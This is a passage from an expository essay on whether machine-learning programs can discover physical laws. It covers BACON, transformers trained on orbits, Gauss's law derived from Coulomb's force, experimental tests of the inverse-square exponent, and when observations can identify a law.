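# Can machines learn physical laws from data, and what would that show about simplified models?

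## Laws, models and black boxes

Automated law discovery is a field between artificial intelligence and physics. Its researchers write programs that search observations, such as a planet's positions on successive nights, for the rule behind them. The field is about fifty years old. Its early programs recovered textbook formulas from small tables of numbers, and researchers now also train neural networks on millions of examples. Some hope to do more than recover known formulas. Physicists reach their laws through simplifications, such as ignoring friction, treating planets as points, and working with quantities that suit the mathematics they have. A machine that learned directly from observations might do without these simplifications, and its laws might then show where the simplifications had misled people. Whether that hope is sound depends first on what a law is and how it differs from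 a formula that happens to fit the data.

### One orbit, three accounts

Given an astronomer's table of dates and positions for Mars, a fit is any curve that passes close to the recorded positions, while a prediction is a claim about a position not yet in the table. A good fit can predict well for some time and then fail, as the Titius–Bode rule did. Eighteenth-century astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Heeffer uses the rule as a warning in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The rule is accurate to within about 5 per cent for the first four planets, leaves a gap that the dwarf planet Ceres fills, and holds up as far as Uranus. For Neptune it gives 38.8, but the true figure is about 30.

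Johannes Kepler, who worked from Tycho Brahe's observations in the early seventeenth century, replaced the table with a shape. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so its distance r from the Sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

Here a is half the long axis of the ellipse, e measures how stretched the ellipse is, and θ is the planet's angle from its point of closest approach. By Kepler's second law, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines how the planet's speed changes along its orbit. By his third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of a, with the same constant for every planet. With these rules and a few numbers per planet, an astronomer can predict where Mars will be next year without the table.

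Isaac Newton started from the state of the system, meaning the quantities that suffice to determine its future: positions, velocities and masses. The Sun, of mass M, pulls on the planet with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. The planet's acceleration is therefore

d²**r**/dt² = −GM**r**/|**r**|³

where **r** is the planet's position measured from the Sun and G is the gravitational constant. To find the next position, one computes the acceleration at the present position, uses it to change the velocity slightly, uses the velocity to change the position slightly, and repeats. No ellipse appears anywhere in the procedure. It comes out at the end, for any planet that moves too slowly to escape.

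Newton derived the ellipse: he started from premises and showed mathematically that the result must hold if they do. Together, the premises form an assumed model, which includes the force law, the symmetries, the choice of variables and a decision about what to ignore. For an exact ellipse with the Sun at rest, the model has an inverse-square force, a Sun too heavy to move, and no other planets. Astronomers know that the last two premises are false, so this is a simplified model, or idealisation, meaning a model that people use knowing that it leaves out or distorts something.

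Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe Kepler's geometry as nearly perfect for prediction, yet unable to explain the orbits or help with any other problem. Newton's equation helps with other problems because it can be applied from any starting state. If Jupiter is added as a second source of force, the computed path of Mars departs slightly from an ellipse. If a spacecraft fires its engine, the calculation continues from the new velocity. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly the new escape speed and would leave for good along a parabola. This escape can't be predicted from Kepler's a and e, because they describe the planet's path but not what holds the planet to it.

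A physical law, then, is a general rule that fixes how a system behaves in every situation within a stated domain, including situations that nobody has yet observed. By this definition Kepler's rules are laws too, but with a narrow domain: a light body that circles a heavy one with nothing else nearby. Heeffer asks for more. He holds that a law must also fit with other laws inside a broader theory, and that Kepler's third law became a proper law of physics only when Newton's theory yielded a corrected version of it. In suitable units, for two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ a distance D apart, with period P, that version reads

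(m₁ + m₂)P² = D³

The Sun is so much heavier than the planets that m₁ + m₂ is nearly the same for all of them. This is why Kepler's version works, and also why the full formula is hard to recover from solar-system data alone. *AI Descartes* (2021) acknowledges this difficulty. Its system fits several candidate formulas to the data, and a reasoning module then uses derivation from background theory to pick the candidate that generalises best.

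### Programs that search for formulas

BACON is the best known of the early discovery programs. Pat Langley began it at Carnegie-Mellon University and developed it with Herbert Simon and others. His 1977 conference paper, *BACON*, presented it as a program for finding "simple empirical laws like those found by early physicists". *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) traces BACON back to a 1974 program by Gerwin, which looked for a pattern in ten pairs of noisy numbers, subtracted it, and searched what was left for another.

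Three rules do most of BACON's work. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If some quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity is always constant. The program treats every new ratio or product as if someone had measured it, so the same rules apply again to the results. The first version received distances D and periods P for three imaginary planets:

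| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these as well. The result, D³/P², equals 1 in every row, and Kepler's third law states that this quantity is constant.

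*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* lists the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law among that later version's results, and Langley et al. (1981) added the conservation of momentum in *BACON.5*. BACON.4 could also introduce new quantities. Langley and Zytkow describe a run in which the final temperature of a mixture depended on which liquids went into it, so the program assigned each liquid a number to account for the difference. These numbers amounted to specific heats. Zytkow built a successor, FAHRENHEIT, that looked for both a law's formula and the conditions under which the law holds. It increased a variable until the law failed, then located the point of failure by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

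BACON's creators made a strong claim for it. Heeffer quotes them as saying that its processes, "when executed, actually make scientific discoveries". He disputes this, partly on the ground that they had made up the three planets to fit the law exactly, as they themselves acknowledged. He also points out that a quite different formula passes through the same three points:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

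The three rows in the table cannot distinguish Kepler's law from the quadratic, but a fourth planet at distance 16 would, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. BACON arrives at Kepler's law because it builds ratios and products, whereas a program that fitted polynomials would have stopped at the quadratic. This tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several is called a learner's inductive bias.

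The choice of quantities also mattered. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) notes that BACON received distances and periods, whereas Kepler had lists of planetary positions as seen from the Earth and had to guess that distance and period were the quantities to compare. Given those two columns of figures, some ordinary people can find the law. In the experiment in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), fourteen volunteers received the planetary figures without labels or any hint of their origin, and four found Kepler's law.

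### Networks that predict

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on orbits, researchers give it the first part of a sequence of positions, without any equation of motion, and it predicts the next position. A loss function converts the difference between the predicted and true positions into a single number, which is smaller for better predictions. The training program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce that number, then adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this process many times with other examples.

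Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, leaving out the planets' pull on one another because it is so weak. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. On solar systems kept out of the training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

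Such a network is a black box. Researchers can check its predictions and inspect all 109 million of its parameters, but the parameters look nothing like an inverse-square law, and nobody can read the network's internal rule directly. Makke and Chawla (2025), in *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences*, suspect that this opacity is the main reason physicists have been slow to adopt machine learning. They trace this to a difference in purpose. A machine-learning model has to describe its training data and do well on test data, while a physical model must also connect with existing theories and carry over to other domains.

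Networks have inductive biases too, though these are harder to see than BACON's three rules. They come from the network's design, the form in which it receives positions, and the training procedure. Every learner needs an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which, loosely, no learning method beats another on average if any function might have produced the data. A method that does well on planets must therefore be biased towards the kind of function that planets follow.

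A network can predict orbits in at least two ways, which *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) names after the two astronomers. A Keplerian network fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues the curve. A Newtonian network calculates the force from the last couple of positions and uses it to predict the next one. Both can predict ordinary orbits well, so an observer cannot tell from a good score alone which method a network is using.

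The kind of test matters because a law, by definition, has to hold throughout its domain, including outside the range of the training data. Liu and colleagues generated training orbits with eccentricity e between 0 and 0.8, semi-major axis a between 0.5 and 2, and a central star of fixed mass. A new orbit with e = 0.5 and a = 1.3 is an in-distribution test, because it resembles the training cases even if the network was not trained on it. A comet with e = 0.97 or a planet around a star twice as heavy is an out-of-distribution test. The R² reported by Vafa and colleagues is an in-distribution result, since the held-out solar systems were generated by the same random procedure as the others. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had found the mechanism could be relied on outside the range it has seen, while a curve-fitter could not.

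### The argument for machine-made laws

The idea that a program might find laws without human physics built in goes back at least to 2009. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, reported that their algorithm, later sold as Eureqa, analyzed motion-tracking data from oscillators and double pendulums "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, disputed that description.

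The physicist Max Tegmark has been more guarded. In *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, Wu and Tegmark (2018) built an agent that looks for exact formulas in simulated motion, and they called their goal "quite limited", far short of what human physicists do. They wanted the formulas to be intelligible. It matters a great deal to a physicist whether gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2 or to the power 1.99999314, though the difference is irrelevant to most machine learning.

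*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, by Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), most clearly expresses the hope that machines might improve on human theories. The online discussion *Thoughts on neural networks "discovering" physical concepts* quotes an introduction, apparently theirs, which suggests that physicists' theories may be the ones that "most naturally followed from a previous theory at the time" rather than the simplest ones for the data. It gives the example of quantum theory, which grew out of classical mechanics. A learner without that history might reach a different theory.

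Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. **The data fix the law.** The observations rule out every rival rule. If they do not, a machine's law may differ from the textbook's simply because the data allow both, as three planets allowed both Kepler's law and a quadratic.
2. **A learner that predicts well has encoded the law.** Its success must come from the rule that governs the system, and cannot come from a shortcut that works only on familiar cases.
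3. **People can extract the law and state it.** A rule that stays inside 109 million parameters cannot correct anybody's physics.
4. **The learner is free of human simplifications.** Otherwise a difference between its law and the accepted one might trace back to a choice that its builders made.

The conclusion is that wherever the machine's law departs from the human one, the departure exposes a simplification on the human side.

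Kepler's third law shows how, in the best case, a machine could reveal that a known law is a simplification. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so Newton's version of the law makes its period of nearly twelve years about two days shorter than that of a very light planet at the same distance. Kepler's version gives both planets the same period. If astronomers had only Kepler's version, and a network trained on very precise observations yielded a formula that included the planet's mass, they would learn that they had been leaving out something that mattered without knowing it.

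## Gauss's law as a consequence of an assumed model

Gauss's law, one of Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, relates the electric field on a closed surface to the charge inside. Students usually learn it as a basic fact about nature, and measurements around charged objects agree with it. It also follows in a few lines from an assumed model, whose main premise is that the force between two charges weakens as the square of the distance. If the true force were slightly different, the law would be false, but the error might be too small for ordinary measurements to reveal. A machine that learned from those measurements would then have the same difficulty detecting the error as the people who made them.

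### From Coulomb's force to Gauss's law

By Coulomb's law, two charges at rest attract or repel each other along the line between them, with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is their distance apart. The electric field at a point is the force that one unit of charge would feel there. A single positive charge Q therefore produces a field that points directly away from it, with strength

E = Q / (4πε₀r²)

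where ε₀ is a constant whose value depends on the choice of units.

The Feynman Lectures on Physics define the flux of a field through a surface as the average component of the field perpendicular to the surface, multiplied by the surface's area. For the velocity of water, this is the volume that crosses the surface each second. Nothing flows in an electric field, but the same calculation gives a useful number. Gauss's law states that for any closed surface

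flux = (total charge inside) / ε₀

To derive it, take first a sphere of radius r centred on the charge. The field crosses the sphere at right angles and has the same strength all over it, so the flux is the field times the area:

Q / (4πε₀r²) × 4πr² = Q/ε₀

The radius cancels. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the area, but the field on it is a quarter as strong.

For a surface of another shape, we can divide the space around the charge into narrow cones with their tips at the charge. A cone's solid angle Ω is the area it cuts from a sphere of radius 1, so all the cones together have a solid angle of 4π. A cone that meets the surface at distance r cuts out a patch, whose area is r²Ω if it faces the charge squarely. A slanted patch is larger, but the perpendicular component of the field is smaller by the same factor, so the flux is QΩ/(4πε₀) in both cases. This doesn't depend on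 r, and the fluxes through all the patches around the charge add up to Q/ε₀. When the charge lies outside the surface, every cone that enters also leaves, and the inward and outward fluxes cancel.

The last step is superposition: the field of several charges is the sum of the fields that each would produce alone. Their fluxes add too, which gives the law for any collection of charges. Applied to a tiny volume, it becomes

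∇·**E** = ρ/ε₀

where the divergence ∇·**E** is the flux out of the volume divided by the volume, and ρ is the charge per unit volume. Since the law has this proof, Citizendium's *Gauss' law (electrostatics)* classes it as a theorem.

Newton's gravity is also an inverse-square force, so the same steps give a Gauss's law for gravity, with mass in place of charge. This law justifies treating the Sun as a point, one of the simplifications used to model a planet's orbit. If the Sun were perfectly spherical, its pull on anything outside it would be exactly that of a point with the same mass, so the simplification would introduce no error.

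### Changing the force

Suppose that the force really weakens as 1/r^(2+q), where q is a small number. The area of a sphere still grows as r², so the flux through it varies as

r² × 1/r^(2+q) = r^(−q)

The charge inside a closed surface no longer determines the flux through it. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* (Goldhaber and Nieto, 2008) states that "there is no Gauss law relating charge and flux". The electric field would have a small divergence even in the empty space near the charge, as though a thin cloud of charge filled that space.

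If a point charge's field falls off as 1/r^(2+q) with q = 0.01, the flux through a sphere centred on the charge drops by 0.7 per cent when the radius doubles and by 2.3 per cent when it grows tenfold. A network that fits the field to within 1 per cent over a factor of two in distance therefore can't settle whether Gauss's law is true. Extending the range of distances helps only slowly. If q were 0.001, the radius would have to grow about 23,000-fold for the flux to fall by 1 per cent.

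A change in the exponent is only one way for the law to fail. In quantum physics, photons, the particles of light, carry the electromagnetic force, and Maxwell's equations give them no mass. In the 1930s Alexandre Proca wrote down a modified theory that allows a mass, and in it Gauss's law gains a term:

∇·**E** = ρ/ε₀ − μ²V

Here V is the electric potential and μ is proportional to the photon's mass. The new term acts like a spread-out charge of the opposite sign. The potential of a point charge becomes

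V = (Q / 4πε₀) × e^(−μr) / r

and the flux through a sphere around it is

(Q/ε₀)(1 + μr)e^(−μr)

The range of the force is 1/μ. At a tenth of that range the flux is down by about 0.5 per cent, and at the full range by 26 per cent. With a wrong exponent, the flux would fall by the same fraction with every doubling of distance, whereas a photon mass would have almost no effect at short range. Goldhaber and Nieto put the range at no less than about one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At that minimum range, the flux through a sphere one metre in radius would fall short by about two parts in 10²³.

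### Testing the exponent

Physicists have determined the exponent far more precisely than any comparison of forces at two distances would allow. They tested another consequence of the inverse-square law, that there is no field inside an evenly charged hollow sphere. A narrow double cone that opens in opposite directions from a point inside cuts a near patch and a far patch from the sphere. The far patch carries more charge, in proportion to the square of its distance, but its force per unit of charge is weaker by the same factor, so the two forces cancel exactly. With any other exponent they would not cancel, and charge would pass along a wire between the sphere and a smaller one inside it. The experimenter can therefore look for a small signal where the theory predicts none, instead of measuring a small difference between two large forces.

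According to Nieto's *Past, Present, and Possible Future Limits on the Photon Rest Mass*, John Robison made the first test of the force law in 1769. Henry Cavendish also tested it before Coulomb but didn't publish his result. He enclosed a metal globe in two metal hemispheres, connected the globe to them, charged the outside, then removed the hemispheres and found no detectable charge on the globe. James Clerk Maxwell repeated the experiment a century later with a better detector. Plimpton and Lawton placed their detector inside the outer sphere and varied the voltage slowly. Williams, Faller and Hill used a rapidly alternating voltage on a nest of metal shells.

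| Experiment | Result for q | Flux change it allows when distance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cavendish, 1773 | below 0.02 | 1.4% |
| Maxwell, 1870s | below 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003% |
| Plimpton and Lawton, 1936 | below 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 part in 10⁹ |
| Williams, Faller and Hill, 1971 | (2.7 ± 3.1) × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 4 parts in 10¹⁶ |
| Crandall, 1983 | below 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 4 parts in 10¹⁷ |

Physics World calls Richard Crandall's experiment at Reed College the last significant test, but Goldhaber and Nieto judge that no well-substantiated laboratory test has surpassed the 1971 experiment. *Testing non-classical theories of electromagnetism with ion interferometry* proposes a tabletop device that would detect a q of a few times 10⁻²², about five orders of magnitude below Crandall's limit.

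Even these tests depend on an assumption that does not come from the data. Goldhaber and Nieto point out that anyone who wants to set a limit on deviations from a theory must first specify the form of the deviation. Early experimenters tested for a different exponent because they had no reason to single out any particular length. Once physicists took a photon mass seriously, they could use the same apparatus to set a limit on it. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, lists the 1971 experiment as showing that the photon's mass is below 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts. That corresponds to a range of at least 20,000 kilometres, a much weaker limit than the one from astronomy, although the same experiment constrains the exponent extremely well.

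### Coulomb's law from Gauss's law

Coulomb's law can also be derived from Gauss's law, if we assume that the field of a single charge at rest is the same in all directions. The flux through a sphere of radius r centred on a charge Q is then E × 4πr², which must equal Q/ε₀. Dividing by the area gives Coulomb's law, E = Q/(4πε₀r²). The Feynman Lectures take this route. The University of Kentucky lecture notes *Divergence and Curl of E* instead start from Coulomb's law and superposition, then rewrite them in five forms that suit different kinds of problem. For charges at rest, no measurement could favour one starting point over the other.

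Gauss's law remains exact when charges move, but Coulomb's formula does not. For a charge moving at a steady 80 per cent of the speed of light, the field is only 0.36 times the Coulomb value directly ahead of the charge and 1.67 times that value directly to the side. These differences cancel over a whole sphere centred on the charge's present position, so the flux is still exactly Q/ε₀.

Gauss's law can be derived from Coulomb's law, but it also holds in cases where Coulomb's law fails. The derivation alone does not show this, because it only covers cases where its premises hold. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a law as a product of human simplification merely because physicists first derived it from a simplified model.

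Physicists have some freedom over which laws to treat as basic. The magnetic version of Gauss's law, ∇·**B** = 0, states that the magnetic flux out of any closed surface is zero. University of Illinois lecture notes observe that it can count as a consequence of Faraday's law,

∇×**E** = −∂**B**/∂t

together with the fact that nobody has ever observed an isolated magnetic pole. The curl ∇× measures how strongly a field circulates around a point, and the divergence of a curl is always zero. Taking the divergence of both sides therefore shows that ∇·**B** can never change. If it was zero everywhere at the start, it stays zero. Coulomb's law, too, can move from premise to conclusion: Nieto notes that physicists can now view the inverse-square force as a consequence of the photon's having no mass.

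### Conservation laws as conclusions

Charge conservation seems even closer to plain observation than Gauss's law, yet it is also a theorem of Maxwell's equations, as teaching notes from UNLV (the University of Nevada, Las Vegas) show. One of the equations connects the magnetic field with the current density **J**:

∇×**B** = μ₀(**J** + ε₀ ∂**E**/∂t)

where μ₀ is another constant. The divergence of the left side is zero, so the divergence of the bracket must be zero as well. By Gauss's law, ε₀∇·**E** equals ρ, which leaves

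∇·**J** + ∂ρ/∂t = 0

The charge in a region can change only if a current carries charge across the boundary.

Goldhaber and Nieto give a more physical version of the argument. If the flux through a distant surface always measures the charge inside, a charge can't vanish, because the distant flux would have to change at the same instant and no influence travels faster than light. They also show that this conclusion depends on the model. Charge must be conserved if the photon is massless, whereas a photon with mass would allow, but not require, theories in which charge sometimes disappears. Experiments have separately confirmed charge conservation with great accuracy, so the evidence for it does not rest on the derivation alone.

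Emmy Noether published a much more general result of this kind in 1918. Her theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion come from a Lagrangian L, a function that is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Each coordinate xᵢ, with rate of change ẋᵢ, then obeys

d/dt (∂L/∂ẋᵢ) = ∂L/∂xᵢ

Suppose that L stays the same when every coordinate shifts slightly, from xᵢ to xᵢ + εKᵢ, where ε is a small number and the Kᵢ describe the direction of the shift. Noether's theorem states that the sum

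Σ Kᵢ ∂L/∂ẋᵢ

then keeps its value as the system evolves. Every continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity in this way.

For a planet of mass m at distance r and angle θ from a fixed Sun of mass M, the Lagrangian is

L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) + GMm/r

The angle θ does not appear in the Lagrangian L, so rotating the whole orbit about the Sun leaves L unchanged. The conserved quantity is the angular momentum, ∂L/∂θ̇ = mr²θ̇. Since the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out area at the rate ½r²θ̇, this is Kepler's second law. The same result holds if the potential-energy term is any other function of r, so equal areas in equal times are no evidence for an inverse-square force. Adding Jupiter to the model makes L depend on the planet's direction from the Sun, and the planet's angular momentum then drifts.

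A program can also look for such symmetries in trajectories. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance*, using 30 years of daily positions and velocities for 308 asteroids. They gave their program a list of candidate symmetries, including rotations, shifts in position, and a stretch of all positions with a matching shrinkage of all momenta. For each candidate, the program computed the quantity that would be constant by Noether's theorem if the symmetry held, and measured how much it varied. On their scale, the quantities for rotations drifted by at most 0.001, those for shifts by between 0.07 and 0.39, and the one for the stretch by 0.16. The program kept only the rotations. Ibata and colleagues attribute the small drift in the rotation quantities to the planets' pull.

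The program had the list of candidates and Noether's formula, but it had not been told that the rotational symmetry applied to asteroids. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had computed the trajectories from a dynamical model of the solar system fitted to telescope data. The program thus recovered a symmetry from the output of a model in which the Sun's gravity already had that symmetry.

### Programs that recover Maxwell's equations

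A learner that receives only electric field readings from the empty space around some charges can find at most half of Gauss's law, namely that the divergence there is zero. To connect flux with charge, it also needs to know how much charge there is and where. Even then, a flux that varies as r^0.004 might fit noisy readings as well as a constant flux does. If the learner reports a constant, that is due to an inductive bias towards simple formulas.

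Stalzer and Ju (2017), in *TheoSea*, relied openly on such a bias. Their program received the electric and magnetic fields at five points far from a simulated radio antenna, along with vector calculus operations such as divergence and curl. Each operation had a weight, and the program tried combinations from lowest total weight to highest. For each combination, it checked whether some set of constants made the terms sum to zero at all five points. It found ∇·**E** = 0 and ∇·**B** = 0 almost at once. After about a second, it had also found the equations that couple the two fields and the wave equation for light with the correct speed.

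The fields came from a textbook formula that physicists derive from Maxwell's equations, so the equations were already built into the data. The formula is also a simplified model, because it omits a component of the electric field that fades quickly with distance. Without that component the divergence is not exactly zero, but the error is negligible at the distances Stalzer and Ju chose. The data included no charges, so the program found Gauss's law only for empty space. Stalzer and Ju consider adding charges and currents straightforward. They acknowledge in the journal version, *Automated Rediscovery of the Maxwell Equations* (2019), that the method can't yet handle measurement noise.

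Golden, Satapathy and Psaltis (2025), in *Scalable Discovery of Fundamental Physical Laws*, used richer data from a simulation of a turbulent, electrically conducting fluid in a magnetic field. Their program started with 627 candidate terms and repeatedly removed the one that contributed least, until a short equation remained. Many such programs assume that every law describes how something changes with time, so they would miss ∇·**B** = 0, which contains no rate of change. Golden and colleagues avoided this by treating all terms alike. Their program recovered eight equations, and the magnetic Gauss's law was by far the most accurate, with errors of about one part in 10¹⁰ in its coefficients. They attribute this to the simulation, which computes the magnetic field as the curl of another field. This makes its divergence zero at every step, while numerical errors build up in the other equations.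 The precision is therefore a property of the simulator and adds no evidence about real magnetic fields.

Ibata and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic electromagnetic fields, including false candidate terms to see whether their program would reject them. From exact field values, it recovered the two Maxwell equations that contain a curl and dropped the false terms. A single plane wave was the exception, because for such a wave one of the false terms is always proportional to the field itself and no calculation can separate them. Adding waves of other lengths removed the ambiguity. Every equation in the test was for a rate of change, and the candidate terms included no divergence, so the program could not have found either of Gauss's laws. The argument from Faraday's law shows that the curl equations keep the magnetic divergence constant over time but don't determine its value.

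Noise was a more practical obstacle. When a neural network had to estimate the fields' derivatives from noisy values, the program rejected the false terms at a noise level of one part in a million but accepted them at one part in 100,000. Ibata and colleagues then ruled out the false terms before the search began by supplying the physical units of the permitted constants, but the coefficients were still wrong by 17 per cent at one part in 100,000 and by 40 per cent at one part in 10,000. Results this inaccurate could not reveal a departure from Gauss's law anywhere near as small as the limits set by the shell experiments.

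A network can also learn a consequence of Maxwell's equations without producing any equation. In *Magnetic field regression using artificial neural networks for cold atom experiments* (2023), a network learned to predict the magnetic field at one place from sensors at others. Maxwell's equations imply a fixed relation between such readings, and the network's error fell steeply once there were enough sensors to determine that relation. The paper takes this as a sign that training brings the network closer to the true relation. That is plausible, but the fall in error is only indirect evidence for it, and a relation between readings at particular points is much narrower than a law.

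Other networks satisfy Maxwell's equations because their designers built the equations in. *Fast Reconstruction of Exact Maxwell Dynamics from Sparse Data* (DeGenaro, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which every hidden unit is an exact solution of Maxwell's equations for empty space. After a few seconds of training, it can reconstruct a whole field from scattered readings. If photons had mass and the readings reflected it, the network would still produce a field with zero divergence.

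## When observations are enough to fix a law

In the tests of Coulomb's law, rival force laws predicted slightly different readings, so better instruments could in principle separate them. Sometimes rival laws predict exactly the same readings, and then more precision doesn't help. A law is identifiable if a learner can use the permitted observations to tell it apart from every rival under consideration.

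### Two forces and one circle

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives a simple example of a law that is not identifiable. A body moves around a fixed centre. Under an inverse-square law, as for a planet, its acceleration towards the centre is 1/r² at distance r. Under a spring law, the acceleration is r, so it grows with distance. In these units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1.

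A body that circles at radius r with speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r. At radius 1 and speed 1, this equals 1, which both laws supply. The body therefore follows the same circle with the same timing under either law, and even an endless, noise-free recording would fit both laws perfectly, as well as any mixture of the two. A learner with only this recording could only guess which law is correct.

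At other distances, the two laws give different accelerations. If an experimenter releases the body from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. At time 0.4, the body is at radius 1.980 under the inverse-square law and 1.842 under the spring law, a gap of 0.138.

Suppose that each reading of the radius has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two laws are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to pick the one whose prediction is closer to the reading. The dividing line is at 1.911, which is 0.069 from each prediction. When the experimenter averages the readings from n releases, the random error shrinks by a factor of √n, and the chance of picking the wrong law is

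Φ(−0.069√n / 0.1) = Φ(−0.69√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error falls below z standard deviations. This gives 24.5 per cent after one release and about 1.5 per cent after ten.

The choice of experiment matters as much as the number of repetitions:

| Release radius | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Releases needed for at most 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
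| 1 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

Some releases don't help distinguish the two laws. A body released from a radius of about 1.031 reaches the same distance at time 0.6 under both, because the spring pulls harder outside radius 1 and the inverse-square force pulls harder inside it. Yuan and Liu calculate that an additional reading at time 0.3 would differ between the laws, but by so little that the experimenter would need 22,772 releases to tell them apart.

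None of this casts doubt on Newton's law, because astronomers have observed more than one circular orbit. Under a spring law, all orbits have the same period. A second planet four times as far out would distinguish the two laws, since its period would be eight times as long under the inverse-square law. A single elongated orbit would also distinguish them, because a planet comes closest to the sun twice per orbit under a spring law but only once under Newton's.

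### Which laws an experiment can separate

Yuan and Liu prove that a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for every pair of candidate laws, some permitted experiment gives different average readings under the two laws.

One half of the proof covers two laws that no experiment can separate. The learner receives the same kind of record whichever law is true, so it must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. A larger network or a longer recording would not help. For the other half, Yuan and Liu construct a working method that lists a finite number of representative laws, calculates the readings each would produce, repeats the experiments until the averages are precise enough, and picks the law with the closest match.

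An unknown sensor can also make a law unidentifiable. Take a system with state x and an input u that the experimenter controls, and let y be the sensor's reading:

ẋ = −x + gu,  y = cx

Here g is the physical strength of the input and c is the scale of the sensor. If all that anyone knows is that c times g equals 1, then y obeys

ẏ = −y + u

whatever the value of g. A learner could predict every reading for every input and still not know g. Trying further inputs would not help, but one reading of a known state would, because it reveals c.

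Similarly, astronomers can support the inverse-square form of Newton's law from angles alone, but they can't determine GM in ordinary units that way. If every distance in the solar system were λ times as large and GM were λ³ times as large, the planets would trace the same paths across the sky at the same times. To determine GM, astronomers also need one distance in kilometres, such as the distance to Venus measured by radar.

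Even an identifiable law may take a lot of resources to find. Let d be the number of quantities the law depends on, including positions, velocities and any controls. For a law of unknown form, Yuan and Liu show that halving the typical error multiplies the resources needed for the experiments by 2^(d+4). This factor is 32 for one quantity, 256 for a body moving in a plane (two positions and two velocities), and 1,024 for a body moving in three-dimensional space.

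The factor has two sources. To halve the error, the learner must divide the range of each quantity twice as finely, which gives 2^d times as many starting points. At each starting point, it must also estimate how fast the state changes by watching for a short time and dividing the displacement by that time. Halving the error means watching for half as long, so that the body stays closer to its starting point. The shorter time doubles the effect of noise on the estimate, but the learner can tolerate only half as much error as before. It must therefore reduce the noise by a factor of four, which takes sixteen times as many repetitions.

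This is a worst case that assumes only limits on how large and how steep the law can be. If a learner already knows the form of the law and has to estimate only one number, halving the error typically takes four times as many measurements, no matter how many quantities the law involves.

The theorems have several assumptions:

- The true law belongs to a known set of candidates. This set must be compact, which means roughly that a finite list can approximate all its members to any chosen accuracy.
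- A small change in the law causes only a small change in the average readings.
- The noise is normally distributed, has a known size that does not depend on the law, and is independent from one run to the next.
- For the result about cost, the experimenter can also start the system in any chosen state and measure the whole state.

Yuan and Liu state that their sufficient conditions for recovery do not cover passive video. They count only the resources used by experiments, not the computation, which they acknowledge might be prohibitive. The first assumption, that the true law is in the candidate set, is the most serious problem for the hope that machines will expose human simplifications. If a simplification has excluded the true law from the set, the method will return the wrong law however many experiments it runs.

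### What a single recording can fix

Two laws agree on a recording when the difference between them is zero at every state the system passes through. On the circle, r is always 1, so the difference r − 1/r² is zero. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*. For most of the usual classes of candidate equations, a recorded solution fixes its equation if and only if no function in the class, other than the zero function, vanishes on all the recorded values.

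Their example of a failure is a solitary wave, a single hump that travels without changing shape. Such a wave satisfies the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. It also satisfies a much simpler equation, in which waves of any shape travel at one fixed speed. A program given data from only this wave cannot determine which equation is correct. Adding data from a taller wave would distinguish the two, because taller waves travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation.

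Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, show that a conserved quantity always creates this kind of ambiguity unless something else narrows the candidates. Suppose that a system follows the law ẋ = F(x) and that its energy E keeps the value E₀ throughout the recording. Then the law

ẋ = F(x) + (E(x) − E₀) G(x)

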